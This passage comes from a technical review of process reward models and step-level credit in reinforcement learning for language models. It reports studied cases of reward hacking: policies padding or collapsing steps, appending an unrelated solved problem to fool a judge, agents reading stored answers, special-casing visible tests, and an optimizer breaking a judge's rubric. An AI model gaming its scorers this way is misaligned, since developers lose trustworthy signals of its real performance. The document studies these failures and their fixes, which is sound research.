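where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct according to the PRM and $y$ is 1 if the final verdict is yes. The policy learned to break simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at iteration 80 and in 39 steps at iteration 270, by which time it was spreading basic arithmetic over several steps.

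Splitting steps adds little to the reward directly. If one step is wrong in both versions, the share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the spread of rewards within the group. If every attempt has the same final verdict and half of them use the longer version, the long attempts get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, however small the difference in reward. A tiny bias in the step scores can therefore determine the whole update when outcomes are the same.

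Rahman and colleagues also used the step verdicts to cancel an attempt's advantage on some of its steps. A step kept a positive advantage only if it was marked correct, and a negative advantage only if it was marked incorrect. Solutions kept getting longer unless a penalty limited the number of steps. Their explanation is that the PRM marked few steps wrong in long solutions, so most steps kept their advantages and the filter had no effect.

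That explanation holds for successful attempts but not for failed ones. In a failed attempt, the filter cancels the negative advantage of every step marked correct. If the PRM marks nearly all steps correct, a long failed solution receives almost no penalty, while a long successful one keeps its full reward. This asymmetry would favour length even if long solutions succeeded no more often.

With a third reward, the policy did the opposite and put its entire solution into one step. Each correct step earned $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps, so a fully correct solution earned 1 in total, whatever its length. But training subtracted a baseline, the group's average step reward, from every step, so a solution with more steps lost more. Suppose 15 attempts have ten correct steps each and one attempt has a single correct step. The average step reward is about 0.106. Before scaling, each ten-step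 attempt ends up with 10 × (0.1 − 0.106) = −0.06, and the one-step attempt with 1 − 0.106 = +0.89.

*Stop Summation* reports the same exploit with a similar per-step baseline. The policy ended up writing one excessively long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. The paper avoided this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum allowed length, so the number of steps no longer mattered.

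### Looking right at the end

*Stop Summation* suggests generative PRMs as a possible fix for empty replies. Such a PRM can read the whole solution before judging it, but Rahman and colleagues found a different weakness in their experiments. Their policy tried the given problem, failed, and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM evaluated the appended problem and accepted the whole response.

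When a policy was trained with either of two PRMs that judged steps, its reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 iterations, and its accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. Training with a scorer that gave only a final verdict failed in the same way, but not until about iteration 400. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to a response with more than one answer or with any text after the answer. Under these rules, a policy trained with their best PRM averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers. That reward used only the PRM's final verdict, so the result doesn't show that adding its step scores would be safe.

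The last step also decides the reward when a PRM estimates eventual success. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their training run with the smaller Skywork PRM, using its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, whereas with the Qwen PRM it had stopped attempting the problems.

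To find out how much of the gain came from wording, researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions scored by the PRM | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 0.226 the content component and contrast the stylistic part with advances in reasoning. But accuracy stayed near zero, so there is no sign that the remainder reflects better reasoning. Rephrasing leaves many other features unchanged, such as the number of steps, the kinds of calculation, and whether the last step includes a claim to have found the answer. The PRM could be rewarding any of these too highly.

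The 43% is also uncertain because rephrasing may lower scores by itself, and Tiwari and colleagues didn't rephrase the solutions from before training as a control. In their earlier test of ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average. If it lowers the smaller PRM's scores as much, wording accounts for about 38% of the gain.

Both runs are strong evidence that a policy can raise these PRMs' scores without solving more problems. But this policy could solve almost none of the problems it was given, so there was hardly any correct reasoning for a good reward to reinforce. The runs therefore don't show how the same PRMs would do on problems that the policy solves half the time.

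### Which exploit comes first

A scorer may have many weaknesses, and a policy can only exploit the ones it samples. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which weakness a policy would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a model judge's verdict on the final answer as the only reward. They tracked 14 patterns of degenerate answer, none of which solves the problem or contains any real mathematics.

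For each pattern they measured two rates in advance. The propensity $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the judge accepts it as correct. With $N$ attempts per iteration, the exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

which is the expected number of wrongly rewarded attempts per iteration. In these runs $N$ was 256. A pattern that appears in 1% of attempts and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 1.5.

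The policy rarely produced these patterns on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matching any of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on the starting policy. This let them vary propensity independently of the false-positive rate.

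A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrongly accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and its propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 of them, it ranked highest on neither.

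The patterns together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so Lyu and colleagues also ran a milder test with only two patterns, which together replaced 3 to 3.8%. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the two rates gave different predictions. Exposure predicted correctly in all six runs. It also did so in three of four further runs in which a rule blocked one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering a weakness. In the run where it failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely above the 26% acceptance rate for all the starting policy's answers, so the policy gained little by producing it.

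Exposure is less clearly better at predicting whether a pattern gets exploited at all. Its AUROC in the core runs was 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. Once one pattern dominates, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it if the policy still samples it.

### When exploitation begins

Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began. In the main runs, exploitation began after 234 to 804 rewarded attempts with a given pattern, which suggests that it starts after a roughly fixed amount of reinforcement.

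The runs without exploitation may have been too short for it to develop. No pattern with an initial exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, but each run lasted only 300 iterations. At 1.92 per iteration, a pattern whose frequency doesn't change collects 576 rewarded attempts in that time, which is within the range just given. Patterns with lower exposure might take off in a longer run. The unseeded policy had an exposure below 0.03 for all patterns together, or at most nine rewarded attempts in a whole run, so the lack of exploitation there is weak evidence about what would happen over tens of thousands of iterations.

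Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, and the other used easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 pairs, the policy exploited a pattern in the hard run but not in the easy run, and the reverse never happened. The two sets also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

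GRPO's normalization gives a good reason to expect this result. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard problems, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of attempts early in training, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of almost 1.9. On easy problems, they accepted about 64%, and the advantage was about 0.7.

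Training reinforces a pattern more strongly when the judge rejects more of the policy's other attempts. Suppose the judge accepts the pattern 60% of the time. On hard problems, it accepts only 20% of the policy's other attempts, so training makes the pattern more common. On easy problems, it accepts honest answers slightly more often than the pattern, so training makes the pattern rarer.

### Do the results extend to habits in steps?

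These judges graded final answers, and the experimenters had planted the patterns. Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether exposure also predicts the growth of ordinary step habits, such as restating the goal. The results could also differ for larger policies or longer runs.

The most obvious difference is that a policy produces the step habits without seeding, which favours their spread. If a policy restates the goal in half of its 256 attempts per iteration, and the scorer scores each restatement 0.10 too high, the policy gets 12.8 points of undeserved reward per iteration. The exploits that took off in the seeded runs started with as little as 1.92 points, at one point for each accepted answer. But the comparison is rough, because larger differences in reward between attempts can outweigh a bonus of 0.10, while an accepted exploit earns as much as a correct answer.

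Spurious step habits should also spread fastest on tasks that the policy can't yet solve. If some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, the outcome reward accounts for most of the spread in rewards, so a bonus of 0.10 has little influence. If all attempts fail, only the step scores differ, and GRPO scales up the bonus until it counts as much as a difference in outcome would, as it does with split steps. Developers most want step scores for these same tasks, because outcome rewards provide no training signal when every attempt fails.

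All of the training runs described above involved mathematics, and none of the policies used tools. The arithmetic suggests that, for a coding agent trained on summed scores, the equivalent of endless preparation would be repeated searches and test runs that are safe, look diligent and postpone the risky edit.

Related evidence comes from loops that improve an agent's prompt without changing its weights. In these loops, one model rewrites the prompt, and the system keeps whichever version scores best. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running them for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. The evaluation sets had only 9 to 100 cases, so the report's examples are more useful than its rates.

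In one early prototype, an optimizer was meant to make a judge of code quality agree better with human ratings. It replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for every quality. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's original ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the broken prompt. In another case, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers from their environment, although their real success rate was 68%.

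In Wahi's later system, a model grades each proposed change to the prompt, and the optimizer keeps the grader's objections in its input while it revises. This helps it fix real faults, but Wahi points out that the retries can also end up satisfying the grader without improving the agent's work on the task. Before keeping a change, the system checks whether the agent's pass rate has dropped. For contract work with free-form output, however, another model judge decides what counts as a pass, so a change that only made the agent's phrasing more acceptable to that judge would survive this check too.

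## Which changes to the reward help, and what do they cost?

The remedies already mentioned include PURE, which gives the lowest step scores the most weight; CoLD, which subtracts a length penalty; and PRISM, which trains the scorer on pairs of steps with the same prefix. Developers can also reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success, tie the step scores to the outcome, correct the scorer's internal features, limit the scores' influence, or not use step scores.

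### Paying for change

A scorer that gives each prefix its chance of success pays an inert step as much as the step before it. Ng, Harada and Russell described a general way to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays each step for the change in potential:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

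Here $s_t$ is the state before the step, which for a language model is the prefix, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt with $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished attempt has a potential of zero, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This sum is the same for all attempts at a task, so the added rewards can't change which attempt has the highest total reward.

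In the coding example from the first section, with $\gamma=1$, the shaping rewards equal the increments, which are 0.20 for the search, 0.40 for the edit and zero for the three inert steps. When the attempt ends, its potential drops from 1.00 to zero, so the shaping rewards sum to −0.40. A failed attempt at the same task also gets −0.40 in total, so only the outcome reward differs between the two attempts.

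The guarantee depends on penalizing falls as well as rewarding rises. If the agent reverts its correct edit and then makes it again, it loses 0.40 and then regains it. If the developer rewarded only rises, the agent would gain 0.40 from every such loop.

The potential must also return to zero at the end of the attempt. Otherwise, the total reward includes the scorer's score for the finished attempt, and the policy can increase its reward by making that attempt look good.

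A more common exception arises from how training turns shaping rewards into advantages. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's advantage includes all later rewards, so the shaping rewards from step $t$ onward add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ when $\gamma=1$. That sum is fixed before the policy chooses the step, so on average the shaping rewards favour no step over another, though they can reduce noise. Some methods instead use only the immediate shaping reward as the step's advantage, which makes credit more local but gives up the guarantee. Suppose an agent special-cases the visible test, and the estimated chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.90 before the hidden tests fail. That edit gets an advantage of 0.30, and the later loss falls on a different step.

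Immediate rewards also favor steps that change nothing if the potential is negative and the discount is below 1. For example, if the potential is the logarithm of the chance of success, a 10% chance gives a potential of about −2.30. With $\gamma=0.99$, a step that changes nothing then earns 0.023, and fifty such steps would earn more than solving the task.

A step that contributes nothing gets zero reward only if the scorer's estimate stays the same. If the scorer wrongly raises its estimate by 0.10 after a step that only restates the goal, that step gets a reward of 0.10. Rewarding the change in the estimate therefore stops a step from getting credit for earlier progress, but it doesn't correct a scorer that responds to the wrong features.

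### Credit between tool calls

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply this idea to agents that search for documents and answer questions. They train no scorer. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting policy reads the trajectory so far and assigns a probability to the correct answer. If $\bar\ell_k$ is the average log-probability per token of that answer after $k$ calls, the remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$, and the next call earns

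$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap earns a credit of 0.69 at any stage. Narrowing it from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore earns 0.69, while the same absolute change from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so extra calls that leave the gap unchanged add nothing.

In one example, the agent had to identify the venue of a boxing match. Its first search earned 0.88, and opening a match report that named the venue earned 5.86. The agent then searched the page for the venue's name, which earned 0.00.

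However, TRACE doesn't train on these credits alone. A search may only list the page that a later call opens, so each call also receives a share of the credit for the next two. Calls near the end also receive a share of the outcome advantage, and every call receives the ordinary GRPO advantage. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the first two additions sacrifice the exact cancellation to provide delayed credit and a link to the outcome.

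The effect on the redundant call is larger than that remark suggests. The last column below applies their listed settings to the boxing example, assuming two of the eight attempts succeeded.

| Tool call | Credit for the change | GRPO advantage | TRACE advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | +0.88 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Opens the match report | +5.86 | 1.73 | 2.83 |
| Looks for the venue again | 0.00 | 1.73 | 2.29 |

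The last call changed nothing, yet it gets 81% as much credit as the decisive call and more than GRPO would give it. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper lists a step-credit weight of 0.2 in its settings but tests values from 1 upward. With any positive weight, though, the outcome share raises the advantage of the last tool call in a successful attempt.

TRACE still did better than outcome rewards alone. Average accuracy across four search benchmarks rose from 29.5% with GRPO to 34.0% with TRACE for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and from 32.5% to 38.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These were mostly single training runs, so small differences mean little.

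The gains seem to come more from measuring progress relative to the remaining gap than from the cancellation. On BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO reached 30.0% accuracy. Rewarding the raw change in log-probability gave 32.4%, although those rewards also cancel. Dividing each change by the remaining gap gave 34.6% without exact cancellation, and the logarithmic version gave 35.5%. Spreading credit over too many later calls lowered accuracy to 28.9%, slightly below GRPO.

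The measure is also an imperfect guide to a call's effect. It can rise as soon as the correct answer appears in a search result, whether or not the agent recognizes it. In another example, two pages that looked plausible but didn't contain the answer scored −1.03 and −1.04, so the measure can penalize a call as harmful when it only adds irrelevant text. TRACE also needs a short correct answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the method would work without changes for a coding agent, whose correct output may be a patch to several files.

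### Tying steps to the outcome

In mathematics, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a PRM whose step scores combine into a prediction of the outcome. They call the method conditional reward modeling (CRM). The PRM estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ makes a correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still on track after step $t$, and the reward for that step, are

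$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big), \qquad r_t = \log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

The rewards of a complete solution add up to $\log S(T)$. Training raises $S(T)$ for solutions with a correct answer and lowers it for the others. It also teaches the PRM to locate the first error.

No step can earn a positive reward, so padding can't increase the total. Ten extra checks with an estimated error risk of 1% each lower the total by about 0.10, whereas summing ordinary PRM scores of 0.9 for the same checks would add 9.

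The training results fit this difference. When the policy was trained on rewards from an ordinary PRM or from PQM (a PRM trained to rank steps), its reward rose quickly while its accuracy fell. Its solutions became very long, and their repetition score came close to the maximum. The policy trained with CRM did not collapse in this way. The table gives average accuracy on all six benchmarks and separately on the three larger ones, because the other three have only 30 or 40 problems each.

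| Reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six benchmarks | Three larger benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | 46.8% |
| PURE | 42.2% | 47.8% |
| Correct final answers only | 43.7% | 50.9% |
| CRM only | 48.5% | 52.4% |
| CRM and correct final answers | 49.7% | 55.2% |

Much of CRM's lead over training on correct answers comes from AIME 2024, where it solved 13 of 30 problems instead of 9. On the larger benchmarks, its lead is 1.4 percentage points without the outcome reward and 4.2 points with it.

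Zhang and colleagues derive $r_t$ from potential-based shaping, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential. The shaping theorem guarantees that adding such a term to an existing reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, but the CRM-only run has no existing reward. The potential also doesn't return to zero at the end. If it did, the rewards would add up to the same total for every attempt, and the policy would have nothing to learn from. The policy in this run maximizes the PRM's prediction of success, so the theorem doesn't protect against errors in that prediction.

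$S(t)$ is closer to the chance that the solution contains no fatal error so far than to the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer, although the CRM paper also describes it as the latter. It starts at 1 for every problem, however hard, and can only fall. A decisive insight and a faithful restatement can both get a reward near zero, so CRM removes the bonus for steps that contribute nothing without identifying the steps that help.

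The formula could also be exploited in another way. An attempt that consists only of a harmless opening sentence could receive a total close to zero, the highest possible, unless the PRM has learned that such an attempt fails. The reported runs did not collapse into short replies, but this has happened with other PRMs.

The drawback is that training the PRM requires first-error labels as well as outcomes. In best-of-128 selection on MATH500, the PRM trained without these labels chose a correct answer 38.2% of the time, compared with 44.8% for simply choosing the most common answer. It reached 47.6% with a tenth of the labels and 56.6% with all of them. The labels came from Math-Shepherd, so they have the faults of Monte Carlo labels.

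CRM also made phrases such as "let's check" more frequent while accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of more meaningful reasoning, but the count includes checks whether or not they affect the answer. Finding out whether the new checks do would require a test.

### Correcting the score

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, leave the PRM unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. They draw a causal graph with three variables: the reasoning $X$, its score $Y$, and features $Z$ that have nothing to do with correctness, such as style or step length. In the graph, $Z$ affects both what the policy writes and how annotators score it. The path from $X$ back to $Z$ and on to $Y$ is called a backdoor path, because it links reasoning and score without passing through correctness. The standard correction averages over the values of $Z$:

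$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z=z]\,P(Z=z)$$

The notation $do(X)$ means that someone sets the reasoning rather than observing it. The method therefore scores a solution as if it had each style in turn, and weights each score by how common that style is.

To find $Z$, Song and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the PRM's internal states. They select the features whose activity differs clearly between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. They then set these features to a range of typical values, run the rest of the PRM's calculation each time, and average the scores.

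With beam search, this raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy improved for all twelve combinations of policy, PRM and dataset. Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of wrong steps by about 0.04 on average, while adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores. Song and colleagues trained no policy on the corrected scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit other features.

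The gains suggest that the selected features affect the PRM's errors, but they do not show that these features are unrelated to correctness. Wrong steps differ from the comparison group in correctness, so the selection favours any feature that tracks mistakes. For example, a feature that responds to contradictory inequalities could be selected even though it carries useful information. Isolating style would require comparing steps that are equally correct but receive different scores.

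A related problem with the causal graph is that style and length are properties of the written solution, not separate factors that exist before it. Task difficulty would be a confounder in the usual sense, but changing a style feature inside the PRM doesn't hold difficulty constant.

Some of the labels also look wrong. The appendix presents two solutions as examples of faulty steps that received high scores, but both solutions are correct as printed. One finds that the foci of a hyperbola are $2\sqrt5$ apart. The other finds $a=-256$ for a cubic equation, and the step labeled faulty is a valid check that the sum of the roots is positive. If the training labels contain similar mistakes, the correction may lower the scores of some valid checks.

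Correct but inert steps all belong to the "normal" group. The method searches for features that make wrong steps score well, so it would reduce credit for a restated goal only by accident.

### Limiting what step scores can do

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, use step scores only as penalties, so a step that has no effect on the outcome can lose reward but can't earn a bonus. After each attempt, the agent's own model reads the trajectory and its outcome, then lists errors. Each entry gives the type of error, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards entries whose quotation doesn't appear in the step.

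The size of the penalty depends on how strongly each type of error is associated with failure among attempts at the same task. If $x_k$ is the number of errors of type $k$ per step and $w_k$ the price of that type, the total penalty for an attempt is

$$P = \lambda\,\min\Big(1, \sum_k w_k x_k\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. A further cap keeps $P$ below the difference in reward between success and failure. Training then divides the penalty among the steps with errors. In the comparison across whole attempts, a step from a successful attempt always keeps a higher score than one from a failed attempt, whatever the diagnosis says.

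The table compares three ways of training the same 4-billion-parameter policy, all starting from a version that had learned to diagnose errors. GiGPO is an outcome-based method that also compares steps taken in similar situations. In ALFWorld, agents do household tasks in a text environment, and in WebShop, they find and buy a product.

| Training method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search questions, average accuracy |
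|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

FAULT helped most where attempts were longest. The step limits were 30 for ALFWorld, 15 for WebShop and 4 for the search questions. The WebShop comparison somewhat favours FAULT, because only FAULT trained on a score with partial credit.

The quotation check confirms only that the quoted words appear in the step, not that the step was an error or that the error mattered. It accepted 95.4% of the errors listed by the stronger model that supplied the first diagnoses. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's own diagnoses placed the most important error within two steps of the reference only 48% of the time. In 82 of 300 failed attempts during training, the most heavily penalized step matched the decisive error another model chose with hindsight.

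The values assigned to errors have a similar weakness, and Zhu and colleagues say that they are associations, not causal effects. Comparing attempts at the same task holds difficulty constant, but an agent that is already failing may make many kinds of errors that didn't cause its failure.

Penalising errors per step also gives the model an incentive to add harmless steps. Two errors in ten steps give a rate of 0.20, but adding ten harmless steps lowers it to 0.10 and can halve the penalty. Zhu and colleagues chose rates so that training wouldn't favour short attempts merely for containing fewer errors. Attempts still got shorter, averaging 12 steps late in training compared with about 22 for GRPO, perhaps because the diagnoses also flagged wasted steps.

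Limiting the penalty over time may have mattered more than the prices. In the full method, $\lambda$ rises from a low value and then fades to zero. A version with constant $\lambda$ reached 79.1% on ALFWorld, slightly below GiGPO, while a version with fixed prices and no cap reached 89.6%. These runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results fit the idea that step scores are safest when used only temporarily.

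### Penalties for repetition and the value of checks

Zhu and colleagues report that agents trained with FAULT were faster to reduce how often they returned to places they had already searched. In a household simulation, checking an unchanged cupboard again is usually wasted effort, but for a coding agent, rerunning a test after an edit can be the most useful step.

In an earlier example, testing a patch that was right with probability 0.8 raised the chance of success by 0.10. Suppose the agent has run the same test before, but has since edited the code. A penalty of 0.05 for every repeated call leaves the test worthwhile, while a penalty of 0.15 teaches the agent to skip it. A safer rule penalizes a repeated call only if nothing that could affect the result has changed since the last one. A program can check this by comparing files in a repository, but it can't check it for a website or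 a slow job on another computer.

Learning the charge from outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at one task, with these invented results:

| Course of the attempt | Repeats the test | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug after the first edit | No | 50 | 45 |
| Bug after the first edit | Yes | 40 | 24 |
| Bug after the first edit | No | 10 | 3 |

When there is a bug, repeating the test raises the success rate from 30% to 60%. But across all attempts, the rate is 60% with a repeated test and 80% without one, because the agent repeats the test only when something has gone wrong. If a diagnosis labelled repeated tests as errors, FAULT's method would penalize them and discourage a useful check.

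Rewarding each step by the change in the estimated chance of success treats checks better, provided the estimates are accurate. In the example where the patch has a 0.8 chance of being correct, a pass gets a reward of 0.2 and a failure gets −0.3. The average reward is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10, which is how much the check raises the chance of success. Repeating the same test after a pass earns nothing, so there is no need for a separate penalty for repetition.

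### Hiding the agent's narration from the scorer

Another option is to show the scorer only actions and tool outputs, without the text the agent writes around them. As an earlier section described, that text can sway a judge even when a web agent's actions stay the same.

In the first section's coding example, this would remove the restated goal and the announcement, which earned 1.65 of the 2.55 points that the judge gave to inert steps. The other 0.90 points went to the repeated test, which would stay in the scorer's input because it is an action.

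The scorer also can no longer determine whether the agent misreported a test result or whether a strange command was part of a sensible plan. The method can't work for mathematics done without tools, because the whole attempt is text.

### The case for outcome rewards alone

A developer who can check outcomes might do best to leave step scores out of the reward. In the mathematics experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training with an ordinary PRM produced a worse policy than rewarding correct answers alone, and so did PURE without an outcome reward. On the search questions in *My FAULT*, plain GRPO beat the more elaborate method by 1.9 points when both started from the same model. Outcome rewards also need no step labels, diagnoses or extra scoring during training.

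Tao and colleagues object that outcome rewards give too much credit to irrelevant actions in successful attempts. These errors mostly average out, unlike a scorer's bias. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task restate the goal, which has no effect, and two of the eight succeed. Under GRPO, the average advantage of the attempts that restate the goal differs from that of the others by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.76. A scorer that adds 0.10 for each restatement creates a constant difference of about 0.23. Averaged over about 11 groups, the chance difference is typically smaller than the constant one.

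Outcome rewards aren't perfectly neutral toward inert steps either. The GRPO objective, as Tao and colleagues write it, divides each attempt's total by its number of tokens. Padding a failed attempt to twice its length therefore halves the penalty per token. Giving every token in the batch the same weight avoids this.

The stronger objection is that outcome rewards often give no signal. In the ALFWorld experiments, all eight attempts had the same outcome in 59% to 64% of groups, so GRPO learned nothing from them. FAULT found a usable difference in every group where all attempts failed and in about 90% of those where all succeeded. Late in training, all attempts succeeded in 70% of its groups, so most of the differences it found came from errors that had not prevented success. The outcome can't show whether correcting those errors made the agent better at the task.
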